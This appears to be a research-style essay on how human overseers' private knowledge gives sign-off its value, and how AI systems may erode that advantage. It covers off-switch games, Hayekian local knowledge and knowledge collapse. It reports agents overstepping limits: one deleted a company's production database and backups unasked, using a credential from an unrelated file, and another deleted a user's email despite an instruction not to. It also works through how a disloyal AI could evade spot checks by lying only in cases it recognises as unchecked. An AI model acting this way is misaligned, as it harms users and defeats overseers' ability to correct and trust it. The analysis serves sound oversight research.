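# Forecasting the Loss of Human Informational Advantage over AI Systems

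## What overseers know that AI systems do not

A human overseer of an AI system is a person or group with the authority to approve, stop or correct what the system does. Overseers are useful partly because they know things the system does not, such as whether a situation is real or a test, what a colleague said in an unrecorded conversation, and what they themselves want. AI systems are acquiring some of this knowledge quickly, and some of it slowly or not at all. Forecasting how long human approval will keep improving AI systems' decisions therefore depends in part on predicting how soon, if ever, the systems will acquire each kind of knowledge.

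On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software platform for car-rental firms, along with the backups. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that the agent was doing a routine coding task when it ran into a credential mismatch, which it chose to fix by deleting a storage volume. It did not ask Jeremy Crane, the founder. A better agent in its place might foresee the consequences of a deletion more accurately than Crane does. Because nobody can reverse this deletion, that agent would stop and ask for Crane's sign-off, which it must have before it acts.

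If Crane has the same information as the agent and is worse at drawing conclusions from it, his yes changes nothing, and his no is more likely to cause a mistake than prevent one. But suppose a customer phoned him that morning to say that its lawyers need last year's bookings, and nobody wrote the call down. Then the agent should ask him, however clever it is, because the right choice depends on a fact that only Crane knows. Such a fact is private knowledge, which is information that an overseer has and the AI system neither has nor can infer from what it has. An overseer has an informational advantage when consulting them can improve a decision because they have private knowledge that bears on it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this point for an idealised human and machine that want the same outcome.

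If a system's aims may be bad, a veto protects people even when they know nothing the system doesn't. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, relies heavily on this reason in the constitution it wrote for them, but it also gives an informational reason. It asks Claude to be wary of acting alone "not because Claude's reasoning is inherently worse than a human's" but because, among other things, Claude often sees little of the wider situation, cannot always check a claim or consult a colleague, and may be the target of deliberate deception. Anthropic expects to allow more independence as tools for sharing context and verifying claims improve, so it treats part of the case for deference (leaving a decision to the overseer when the system could act alone) as temporary.

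### Where an AI system's information comes from

A language model is a program that uses billions of adjustable numbers to turn input text into output text. Developers train the model by repeatedly adjusting those numbers until it is good at predicting a very large body of text, called the training data. The model retains much of what that text contained, though it does not keep a complete copy.

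The second source is the context, which is everything the model can read while it produces an answer, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents a user has supplied. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, current Claude models accept up to a million tokens of context, where a token is a word or part of one. The model by itself keeps nothing from a conversation after it ends, but a system can have memory in the form of notes that it saves to files and later loads into its context. When Anthropic had Claude Fable 5 play the card game Slay the Spire, access to such files improved its play three times more than it improved the play of an earlier model, Opus 4.8.

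An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a browser, a file system or an email account, over many steps, reading the result of each step before choosing the next. It picks up information as it works, but it can also lose it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to delete and to do nothing until she approved. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the same set-up had worked for weeks on a smaller test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent began deleting mail, apparently because it had dropped her rule while compressing the mail to fit its context, though this explanation is a guess. The agent later replied that it remembered the rule and had violated it, but a model's account of its own earlier behaviour is weak evidence.

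Whether knowledge is private therefore depends on the AI system's set-up. For this purpose, a model with access to Yue's email account is a different system from the same model without it.

### Five kinds of private knowledge

Crane's phone call is an example of one kind of informational advantage. There are four others, and they are worth distinguishing because a change in technology can eliminate one without affecting another.

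1. *Knowledge of the test.* An engineer fills an inbox with invented emails to see whether a model will leak them. The engineer knows that the inbox is fake and also knows which behaviour will count against the model. A model could work out the one and stay ignorant of the other, and current models do recognise many tests as tests.

2. *Knowledge of the model's internals and of records it cannot see.* Some researchers have white-box access: they can read and change the numbers a model computes on the way to its output, its internal activations. They may find there a sign of something that the output never mentions. The records are more mundane. One copy of a model sees one conversation, while its developer can look across millions, and Anthropic gives this wider view as a reason for Claude to follow its more specific guidelines.

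3. *Local and tacit knowledge.* Local knowledge concerns particular people, places and moments, and those present hold it, as Crane held the news of the lawyers. Tacit knowledge is knowledge a person can use but cannot fully put into words: a mechanic hears that a bearing is about to fail and could not write down what the sound was.

4. *Knowledge of one's own wants and intentions.* In Anthropic's own example, a user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words to choose from. People also have standing preferences that they would not think to mention even if someone asked about their goals, such as a programmer's wish that the assistant not switch to another programming language. So the holder of this knowledge may not have all of it in words either.

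5. *Deliberate secrets.* Passwords and sealed bids belong here, and so does an exam paper before the exam. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked one of Anthropic's safety checks with two sets of test cases and never gave Anthropic the second, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) recounts. Anthropic therefore could not tune the check to pass it.

Secrets overlap with the other entries on the list, since a secret can be about a test, a model's internals or what somebody wants. They get their own entry because somebody has decided to keep them and bears the burden of doing so, whereas Crane's phone call stayed private by accident.

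### Four ways of losing it

A developer may train a later model on text that contains what overseers know. Claude's constitution is an example. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi argues that the document and discussion of it will spread throughout the training data, with no clean way to filter them out silently. If Anthropic changes the text, later versions of Claude will know, and so will other companies' models.

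An AI system can infer what its overseers know even if no text states it. For example, an airline might tell its customer-service chatbot, without giving a reason, not to discuss the weather. A new employee would probably guess that the airline wants to avoid seeming to give authoritative advice about delays, and Anthropic wants Claude to read such instructions the same way.

People connect agents to shared drives, calendars and inboxes to make them more useful, but an agent with this access can also find things nobody meant to show it, including secrets stored in any file it can read. According to Crane, the PocketOS agent found the credential it used for its deletion in a file unrelated to its task.

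Finally, overseers can lose their advantage without the system learning anything, if they stop acquiring the knowledge themselves. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" among its users, who stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough requests. Anthropic found that by the summer of 2026 users were approving 97% of these requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips them. Most of the commands were probably safe, which partly explains the high approval rate. But an overseer who has stopped reading the commands has no private knowledge about them to contribute.

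### An advantage that has mostly gone: recent events

Until recently, the most obvious thing people knew and models did not was what had happened last week. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* cautions that models may be unaware of anything after their training cutoff, the date when their training data end. The gap between cutoff and release has become short. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the model was released on September 1, 2026, with training data running to June.

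Web search did far more than later training cutoffs to close the gap in knowledge of recent events. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial chatbots over fourteen days in February 2026, using five-option questions about specific details that a language model wrote from each day's BBC News stories. On US and Canadian news, the chatbots scored 51–61% without web search and 89–97% with it, where blind guessing would score 20%. The answer options inflated these scores, since accuracy dropped by about 16 points in a one-day check without them. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) asked for short free answers about events of late 2025 and found a larger difference. The Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2, in its reasoning mode, got 10% right from training alone and 84.5% when allowed up to five searches and five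 page visits. All these models have since had successors.

Models without search inferred some of their correct answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked which US agency had carried out a strike on a Venezuelan dock, many leading models with no internet access correctly named the CIA, though they had not been trained on the event or shown a report of it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to reasoning from the agency's long record of covert operations abroad.

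The material that search failed to find is more informative than the averages. Suzgun and colleagues sorted 1,497 errors by cause, and the largest group, 39%, were failures to retrieve enough relevant material. These failures were concentrated in very local topics. In Hindi, for instance, they involved incidents in villages, details of local administration, and remarks by people whom English-language media seldom cover. Web access also did not make the models good at noticing false premises that someone who was at the event would have corrected. When the researchers added a false detail to questions about real events, accuracy for the four models they tested fell to between 19% and 70%.

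Overseers have mostly lost the broad advantage of living after a model's training cutoff, and what remains looks a lot like local knowledge. An administrator can restore the advantage by disabling web search for an organisation, which stops the model from looking up recent events. Removing facts that a model absorbed in training is not as simple.

### Knowing more and judging better

An overseer can fall behind an AI system without losing any private knowledge. *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (2022) observes that two parties with identical information may still decide differently, because people can do only a limited amount of computation with that information.

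An Anthropic experiment isolates human judgment rather well. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task with Claude Code and, partway through, replaced the text of one approval request with a plainly dangerous command. Testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. Testers stopped only six commands that the classifier let through, so adding human review to the classifier would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943.

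This result is weaker evidence against human sign-off than it appears, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study rather than on a real project. They lacked nearly all the private knowledge a developer would have, such as which server matters or what a customer has just said on the phone, so the experiment measured only their attention. Real use suggests that private knowledge matters, since users reject only 3% of individual commands but 39% of the plans Claude proposes. A plan is a proposal about what to build, and users know what they want when the model does not. Plans are also rarer and more interesting to read, which may explain some of the difference. Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions themselves when the changes to production systems are high-stakes.

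People with private knowledge do not always use it well. They often have no clear idea what information an algorithm has, according to *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022), so Crane might never mention the phone call, assuming the agent knew about it. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) note that decision makers routinely fail to gain from a model's advice even when it carries a useful signal. They show that a decision maker can guarantee an improvement when the human's and the model's errors are negatively correlated, meaning that the two tend to err in opposite directions.

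*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines when a human assisted by an AI makes smaller errors than either would alone, assuming that people misuse AI advice to some extent. The result depends on the AI's capability and on λ, the overlap between what the human and the AI know. If λ is below one half, the assisted human does better than either alone at every level of AI capability up to a threshold, beyond which it is better to bypass the human. With more overlap, there is also a lower limit, because a weak AI can do net harm to the person it advises. As λ rises, the lower limit goes up and the upper limit comes down. The falling upper limit matters for sign-off because an overseer can become superfluous without the system becoming more capable, if the system comes to know the same things as the overseer.

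Nobody can measure an informational advantage while a decision is being made. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) explains why: whether the human and the AI did better together is known only afterward. An estimate therefore has to draw on theorems, laboratory tests, records of expert decisions, developers' reports, observation of what agents can read, and forecasts, each of which captures some kinds of private knowledge and misses others.

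## Theory: when private knowledge gives an AI a reason to defer

The theory of when a machine should defer to a person starts with *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which describes a robot deciding whether to take an action. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human; announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off. The action is worth U to the human, which may be negative, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's objective is to maximize the human's payoff, but only the human knows U.

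A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting for her decision keeps the gains and avoids the losses. Suppose the robot thinks an action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 4 on average and waiting is worth 8, so the robot should wait even though the action is probably good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The benefit shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain of U.

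In this game, the human's private knowledge is about what she wants. A footnote in the paper mentions another kind, noting that a robot that knew her preferences exactly might still lack "some key datum" and choose an action she knows to be disastrous. Crane's phone call was such a datum.

### A game in which both sides know something

A real AI system also knows things that its overseer does not, and Garber and colleagues add this to the game. Chance picks a state of the world, which can include the overseer's preferences as well as outside facts, and the AI and the overseer each observe something about it. The AI then acts, waits or switches itself off. The overseer chooses only if the AI waits. Both players receive the same payoff, and the problem is to find the pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest average payoff.

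In their main example, the File Deletion game, an overseer wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The AI has some code for the job. It is equally likely to be legacy code, which suits version 1.0, or modern code, which suits version 2.0, and only the AI knows which. Neither can tell the other anything. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

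| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the overseer learns nothing about the code from its request. On version 1.0, approval would bring +3 or −5 with equal probability, so she refuses. On version 2.0, approval would bring −1 or +5, an average of 2, so she approves. She gets 0 half the time and an average of 2 the other half, so her overall average is 1.

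The best policy is for the AI to run legacy code without asking and to ask first when the code is modern. Running legacy code is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average. When the AI asks, the overseer can infer that the code is modern, so she approves on version 2.0 and refuses on version 1.0, for an average of 2.5. The two kinds of code are equally likely, so the overall average is (1 + 2.5)/2 = 1.75. Asking selectively does better partly because the overseer learns about the code from the request itself.

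### What sign-off is worth as the AI learns

We can easily extend Garber and colleagues' game to an AI that can partly guess the overseer's secret, a case they do not consider. Suppose the AI has a clue, such as the date on a log file, that lets it guess the version correctly with probability p, where p is at least 0.5 and does not depend on the version or the code.

Take modern code first. With sign-off, it is worth 2.5 on average, as before. Without sign-off, the AI runs the code only when it guesses version 2.0, which it does half the time. Running it then brings +5 with probability p and −5 with probability 1 − p, or 10p − 5 on average, so modern code is worth 5p − 2.5 overall. Sign-off adds the difference:

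2.5 − (5p − 2.5) = 5(1 − p)

With legacy code, the AI never asks, because the overseer would take the code for modern and approve it only on the version where it fails. Legacy code is therefore worth the same with or without sign-off: max(1, 2p − 0.5), where the second term takes over once p passes 0.75 and the AI stops running legacy code when it guesses version 2.0. The totals, averaged over both kinds of code, are:

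- with sign-off: 1.25 + 0.5 × max(1, 2p − 0.5)
- without sign-off: 2.5p − 1.25 + 0.5 × max(1, 2p − 0.5)

The last terms cancel, so the option of sign-off is worth 2.5(1 − p). The value is 1.25 when the AI is guessing blindly, 0.25 when it is right 90% of the time, and 0 when it is always right.

In this game, requiring the AI to ask every time has a value of 1 for any p. An AI that never asks does better once p exceeds 0.7, long before the overseer loses all private knowledge.

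The result also depends on the AI and the overseer being unable to talk. If the AI could tell the overseer which code it had, she could approve only the two good combinations, and waiting every time would be worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2. If she could tell the AI her version, the AI could get the same 2 without waiting at all. Garber and colleagues prove the general result that when one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can make every decision. Crane's sign-off would be unnecessary if he told the agent about the phone call when he set the task. Sign-off is most useful for knowledge that an overseer cannot put into words, or would not think to mention until a proposal made it relevant.

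### The end point: redundant observations

At p = 1 the overseer's observation becomes redundant, meaning that it gives the AI no information about the state of the world beyond what the AI already observes. Formally, the overseer's observation is independent of the state given the AI's observation. Garber and colleagues prove that if the overseer's observations are redundant, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the AI never waits (Proposition 4.3). The reasoning is simplest when the AI can work out exactly what the overseer has seen, because it then knows what she would decide and can do that itself. If her observation is only a noisy version of the AI's, she has even less to add.

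An overseer has fully lost her informational advantage when her observation is redundant, meaning that it adds nothing about the state to what the AI has already observed. This can happen even if the AI is not omniscient. For example, if the AI knows half the relevant facts and the overseer knows only a tenth of them, all within that half, the AI does not need her information. But the state can include what the overseer wants, so her advantage is not fully lost if the AI knows every outside fact but is unsure of her preferences. As long as her observation isn't redundant, her sign-off would be valuable under some payoffs, though not necessarily those of the decision at hand. Redundancy is a form of conditional independence, so statisticians can look for violations of it in records of experts' decisions.

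The same proposition shows that in the opposite case, where the AI's observations are redundant, the AI can always wait without loss. The original off-switch game is an example, since its robot has no information that the human lacks.

### Why counting requests is misleading

Between these extremes, one would expect an AI to defer more as its overseer learns more. Garber and colleagues show that it may defer less. In a variant of the File Deletion game there are three equally likely versions, and the code is of type A or type B:

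| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the overseer can see only whether her version begins with 1 or 2. Approving on the 1-series loses on average, so she approves only on 2.0, and the AI does best by always waiting for her decision. The average payoff is 1. Now suppose she can see the full version number. She can then approve on 1.1 as well, which gains +3 if the code is type B. But she cannot see the code, so she would also approve type A on 1.1, and her veto would only block the +1 that type A earns on 1.0. The AI therefore runs type A without asking and waits only with type B. The average payoff rises to 4/3, and the AI defers half as often.

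Taking information away from the AI can also make it defer less. In another of the paper's examples, a bug-fixing assistant that can distinguish few, some and many bugs waits when there are few or some. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it waits only when there are few. These effects don't depend on signalling, since they persist when the overseer ignores what a request implies about the AI's observation.

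In optimal play, better information can make the AI defer less often, but it never lowers the payoff. A fall in sign-off requests is therefore poor evidence that overseers have lost their advantage, since it could mean that they know more.

### Overlap and double counting

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* drops the assumption in these games that the overseer uses her information perfectly. It represents knowledge as a large pool of equally informative cues. The human and the AI each have some of them, and the overlap λ is the share of the AI's cues that the human also has. The human commits correlation neglect, which means she treats the AI's recommendation as independent evidence and so counts the shared cues twice. A doctor makes this mistake if she reads an X-ray and then becomes more confident because an AI that read the same X-ray agrees with her.

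A human who avoided the mistake would improve on the AI's decisions as long as she had any cue the AI lacked. Her contribution could be large even if she was unreliable on her own. In one of the paper's examples, a disease affects 0.1% of patients, and a doctor and an AI each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one, taken alone, means a 6.5% chance of disease. If their evidence is independent, a flag from both raises the chance to 83%.

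Correlation neglect is why a sufficiently capable AI eventually does better without the human. Suppose the human's evidence is as precise as the background knowledge that everyone starts with. The paper's formula then implies that bypassing her is best once the AI's evidence is about 2.6 times as precise as hers if λ is one quarter, or about 1.4 times if λ is one half. If λ is three quarters or more, bypassing her is best as soon as the AI's evidence is more precise than hers. Better training in how to use AI advice would raise the lower of these thresholds.

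The most useful question for forecasting is how overlap changes as AI improves. According to the paper, λ stays roughly constant as an AI extracts more cues from a fixed pool of accessible material, because the share of familiar cues among the new ones stays steady. λ changes if the pool grows, for instance through new sensors, or if people start paying attention to different things.

But the human can still lose her advantage when λ is constant, because whether her observations are redundant depends on a different fraction, the share of *her* cues that the AI has. If an AI has a hundred cues and the human has only ten of the same hundred, λ is just 0.1, yet she has nothing to add. The share of her cues that the AI has rises as the AI exploits a fixed pool more thoroughly, until only her cues outside the pool remain private. In this model, then, a more capable AI with unchanged access makes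 redundant the part of an overseer's knowledge that was accessible all along, but the rest becomes redundant only if the AI gains new access.

### An agent that stops asking

An AI can also have reason to defer because it is cautious. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe an idealised agent that considers many possible models of the world and keeps only the most probable, enough to cover, say, 95% of its beliefs. It then picks the plan with the best worst-case result across those models. At each step, it lets a mentor choose the action instead if its worst-case estimate for every plan is zero, or if it estimates that the mentor would achieve substantially more than its own plan would in the worst case. The size of the margin it requires is partly random.

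Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. They also prove that, with enough pessimism, the agent will probably never cause a kind of event that has not happened before. Their agent requires far too much computation to build, though they hope practical approximations will keep some of its properties.

The proofs require the mentor's way of choosing actions to be among those the agent considers possible. For protection against catastrophe, people must also trust the mentor not to cause one. The proofs also assume that the mentor's choices depend only on chance and the history the agent has also seen. The mentor may therefore have skill that the agent lacks, but has no private observations, so the agent can eventually learn all it needs from the mentor. The theorem does not cover a mentor like Crane,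 who takes phone calls that the agent never hears about, so it does not prove that cautious agents eventually stop needing overseers who have private information.

### Errors, costs and repetition

Garber and colleagues assume a rational overseer, free feedback and a single round. Each assumption matters in the extended File Deletion game.

If the overseer gives the wrong answer with probability e, sign-off is worth 2.5(1 − p − e) as long as that is positive. An overseer who errs 5% of the time is therefore not worth asking once the AI can guess her version with 95% accuracy, even though her observation isn't redundant. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch, to use an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that when the human is imperfectly rational,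 a robot will keep its off switch working only if it is uncertain. Designers can't simply add uncertainty, because a robot that is too uncertain will ask so often that it is of little use, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out.

The AI should also stop asking sooner if each request reduces the payoff by some amount c. Asking about modern code is then worthwhile only when 5(1 − p − e) is greater than c. With an infallible overseer and c = 0.5, a tenth of what a successful deletion with modern code is worth, the AI should stop asking at p = 0.9.

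Even a worthwhile request may fail if the overseer misreads it. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) imagines a warehouse robot that has detected a collapsing shelf bracket. The operator can't see the bracket. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the robot's next grasp is hazardous, with a loss of 840, and a 70% chance that it is safe, with a gain of 430. Her expected gain is 49, so she would let the robot proceed even if it asked. Asking would reduce the payoff by 100, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack will probably fall. If she understood a request as a warning, she would stop the grasp. The outcome depends on whether she knows why the robot asks, since her authority and her knowledge of what she values are the same in both cases. An overseer who receives hundreds of routine requests has little reason to treat one as a warning.

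The most important omission may be repeated requests. When the overseer answers a request about modern code, she reveals her version, and the next request needs no sign-off unless something has changed. If the version changes between requests with probability r, where r is at most one half, the AI's guess based on her last answer is right with probability 1 − r, so the next sign-off is worth 2.5r. A fixed secret therefore loses its value after one honest answer, but a fact that keeps changing can be worth asking about indefinitely. By this reasoning, what the overseer learns from phone calls should remain a reason to defer for longer than her standing preferences do, unless the AI can also listen to the calls.

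The AI may also be able to learn what the human knows from another source. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot has no other source of information about what the human wants. If it had one, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needed and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference is "hostage to the information architecture". Giving an agent access to more files could therefore weaken its reason to defer.

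### When goals are not shared

All the results so far concern an AI that wants what its overseer wants. If it might not, developers could make deference a goal in itself. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proposes an agent with five separate goals in strict order of priority: deferring, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects and, last, doing its task. Such an agent waits whatever each side knows, so it would still ask if the overseer's observations became redundant, though her private knowledge can make her answer better. Developers would still have to train these priorities into a system accurately, and deference alone doesn't ensure good outcomes. Nayebi shows that an agent can satisfy the requirements for accepting correction and still do harm on average. His proof that the design benefits people assumes that the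 overseer presses the switch whenever her information favours it.

If the AI's goals differ from the overseer's and it has no such priorities, her private knowledge has a different use. She can check what the AI tells her against it. The models above don't cover this use, but a simple calculation illustrates it. Suppose an AI reports on a large number of cases, and the overseer already knows the truth about 5% of them. If the AI can't tell which, and lies in 50 cases, she has a 92% chance of catching at least one lie (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Now suppose the AI can recognise nine in ten of the cases she can check, and never mistakes another case for one of them. If it tells its 50 lies only in cases it doesn't recognise as checkable, her chance falls to about 23%.

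The AI in this example may know the truth about every case, which would make the overseer's knowledge of them redundant. The check still works because only she knows which cases she can check. So an overseer could still catch a disloyal AI even when a loyal one would have no informational reason to consult her. She should tell a loyal AI as much as she can, but if she tells a disloyal one which cases she can check, the check no longer works, and she may not know which kind she has.

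## Theory: local and tacit knowledge, and whether people keep acquiring it

In the off-switch games, an overseer is assumed to know something the AI does not. An older debate in economics and philosophy concerns why such knowledge stays with the person who has it. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that a central planning board might assemble the best scientific experts but would still lack "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows of opportunities that will be gone in a week. Such facts can be as useful as better technology, and they go out of date quickly.

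Hayek thought the board could not collect these facts because they would have to reach it as statistics, which lump together things that differ in location, quality and other ways that may matter to the decision. The board therefore has to leave the decision to the "man on the spot", or at least make it with his active cooperation, of which sign-off is one form.

Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi's 1966 description of a different obstacle: "we can know more than we can tell". People who can ride a bicycle can't usually describe the small steering corrections that keep it upright. They couldn't phone in this knowledge as Hayek's shipper could, even if the board had time to listen.

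### Which steps an AI system could defeat

These arguments depend on knowledge being hard to transmit and process, and on some of it being impossible to put into words.

Transmission is now the weakest of these obstacles. A shop can send headquarters every sale instead of a monthly total, so nobody has to aggregate the data first. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, point out that a shopkeeper might once have known better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, and that Walmart's analysts can now find this in till data. Cheap networks account for most of this change. AI adds the ability to use scanned paper, speech and video, but Hayek's point still holds for knowledge that nobody records.

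Processing is an obstacle because no planner could read all the facts even if they arrived. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that conscious reasoning handles as little as 60 bits per second. AI models do not share this limit. Their capacity may be enough for a single company, though less clearly for a whole economy.

Articulation is more complicated. Polanyi's premise that people have skills they cannot describe is still true, but with AI it no longer follows that they cannot pass those skills on. Polanyi thought that no schooling in the theory of the motorcar could replace a driver's skill, and he was probably right, but self-driving cars learn from recorded examples. Office skills can spread in the same way. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) describes AI firms asking a client for recordings of its best customer-service workers, so that a model can copy how they solve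 problems without the workers having to explain it.

Cosmos Institute replies with the example of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong while a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. A bank might train a model on transcripts, financial figures and loan outcomes, but the handshake and some of the pauses would be missing because somebody decided in advance what was worth recording. This is a good objection, but it concerns whether the information reaches the model rather than whether the manager can put it into words. A camera would capture some of the missing cues, and an AI that conducted the interview could ask its own questions. The manager's judgment stays private only insofar as it depends on things nobody records. Workers may also hold back. According to Harvard D3, people who learn that their employer can use what they share to train AI may change how much they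 share.

### Who should decide once local knowledge can move

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model a firm with a headquarters and two local managers, such as the managers of two cafés in a chain. Each manager knows her neighbourhood's tastes, and her café is worth nothing without that knowledge. Everyone decides how much effort to invest before bargaining over the proceeds. A manager who owns her café has more reason to learn, because she can profit from her knowledge even if the bargaining fails. Headquarters would invest no more if it owned the café, because it could not run the café without her. The manager should therefore own the café as long as her knowledge can't be transferred. This result is Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's formal version of Hayek's conclusion.

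Now suppose AI turns her knowledge into data that headquarters can hold. Let *m* be the factor by which running the cafés jointly multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and let *a* be the fraction of her return from working with headquarters that she could get alone. Central ownership is then better whenever

*m* > 1 + 3*a*

If *a* is 0.2, joint control must raise returns by more than 60%. In a larger chain, the threshold also depends on how many cafés headquarters can keep track of. With 100 cafés and the same *a*, *m* must exceed about 2.4 if headquarters can keep track of only 50, but only 1.2 if it can keep track of them all. Central ownership can also be better below these thresholds if headquarters' own investment is valuable enough. In that case, the managers put less effort into learning about their neighbourhoods.

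The model is about ownership, so it applies to sign-off only by analogy. But the analogy is fairly close, because making an overseer's knowledge transferable can weaken her claim to decide, even if she is as competent as ever.

This happened in some places long before modern AI. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to emphasise and when to hand out samples. Traffic forecasts could apparently replace much of what a manager contributed to those decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite the four largest firms' share of US retail sales, which has grown from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. This trend is weak evidence about local knowledge, because better logistics or cheaper capital could also have produced it.

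In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published reply, Goldfarb observes that tacit knowledge is often at headquarters. In a franchise, a manual already covers many local decisions, while the skill in marketing and supply chains is at headquarters. AI could give a restaurant owner that skill, and the owner might then do without headquarters. This is a reason to doubt that power will move to the centre, but it also means that headquarters staff, like local staff, can lose the advantage their private knowledge gives them.

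Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people still have advantages in physical skills, in reading faces and voices, in rare cases with little data and in highly individual preferences. They expect these advantages to persist, but in fewer and rarer cases.

### Knowledge that exists only once people act

Some economists think Hayek's argument still holds. Don Boudreaux, who blogs as DBx (2026), quotes the AI company Thinking Machines, which says central planning failed because productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting", not because there was too little intelligence. Boudreaux adds that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can. But better recording weakens most of these obstacles to planning, so a defence of Hayek needs a further argument.

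Hayek's lecture *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* presents competition as a way of discovering facts that nobody would otherwise know or use. Cosmos Institute gives the Walkman as an example. Sony's surveys found no demand for a portable tape player that could not record, but Akio Morita, Sony's co-founder, launched it anyway in 1979. Demand arose partly because the product existed, so no amount of earlier data would have contained that demand.

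This is a strong argument against a planner who hopes to calculate everything in advance, but a weaker one for keeping people in charge of AI systems. Morita didn't know the demand existed either. He bet on it after noticing that people carried large stereos to the beach. An AI system with a budget could also launch a product and watch the sales. Until the product is on sale, nobody knows whether the demand exists, so it isn't anyone's private knowledge. After that, anyone with the sales figures can find out.

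The argument works better for what people want. The economist Lynne Kiesling's *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems* counts a person's preferences and evaluation of trade-offs as part of Hayek's local knowledge. Some of these form only when the person faces a choice. Crane might find out that he dislikes a redesign of his booking page only when he sees it. An AI could predict his reaction, perhaps very well, but could not look it up beforehand, because he has no reaction until he is asked to sign off on the redesign and sees the page.

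### When people stop learning

People have to acquire knowledge, usually with some effort, but the discussion so far has treated the overseer's knowledge as something she already has and an AI might obtain. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens when AI gives people less reason to make that effort.

Each person in the model has to judge a general matter, such as how a disease works, and a matter specific to her own situation, such as what is wrong with a particular patient. General and specific knowledge are complements: each makes the other more useful. A doctor who has noted every symptom but misunderstands the disease cannot treat it, so the model gives specific knowledge no value by itself. In the simplest version, a task succeeds only if both judgments are close enough to the truth, which has probability

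*P*(*X*) × *P*(*Y*)

Here *X* is the precision of her general knowledge and *Y* is the precision of her specific knowledge, where precision is one divided by the variance. *P* rises with precision, but more and more slowly. A precision of 1 gives a 68% chance of being close enough, and a precision of 4 gives 95%.

Her effort produces a private signal about her own situation, which raises *Y*, and a small public signal that adds to everyone's general knowledge. For example, a programmer who tracks down an obscure bug fixes her own system and may post the solution for strangers. She gains almost nothing from the post, so she puts in only as much effort as fixing her own system is worth to her.

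The AI advises her only on the specific matter. The more precise its advice, the less her own effort improves her chance of success. The table illustrates this with a simple calculation, which assumes that general knowledge is plentiful, that the burden of effort rises with the square of effort, and that precision is 1 before any effort or advice.

| Precision of the AI's advice | Precision she adds by effort | Chance she judges her situation correctly | Part of that chance due to her effort |
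|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 73% | 4.4 points |
| 1 | 0.10 | 85% | 1.0 point |
| 4 | 0.015 | 97% | 0.02 points |

She is right to cut back, since learning takes effort and her judgments improve anyway. But her informational advantage nearly disappears, mostly because good advice leaves little room for improvement. Even with her original effort, she would add only 0.3 points in the last row, and learning less reduces that to 0.02. She has stopped acquiring private knowledge, and none of it has leaked, because the AI never sees what she has learned.

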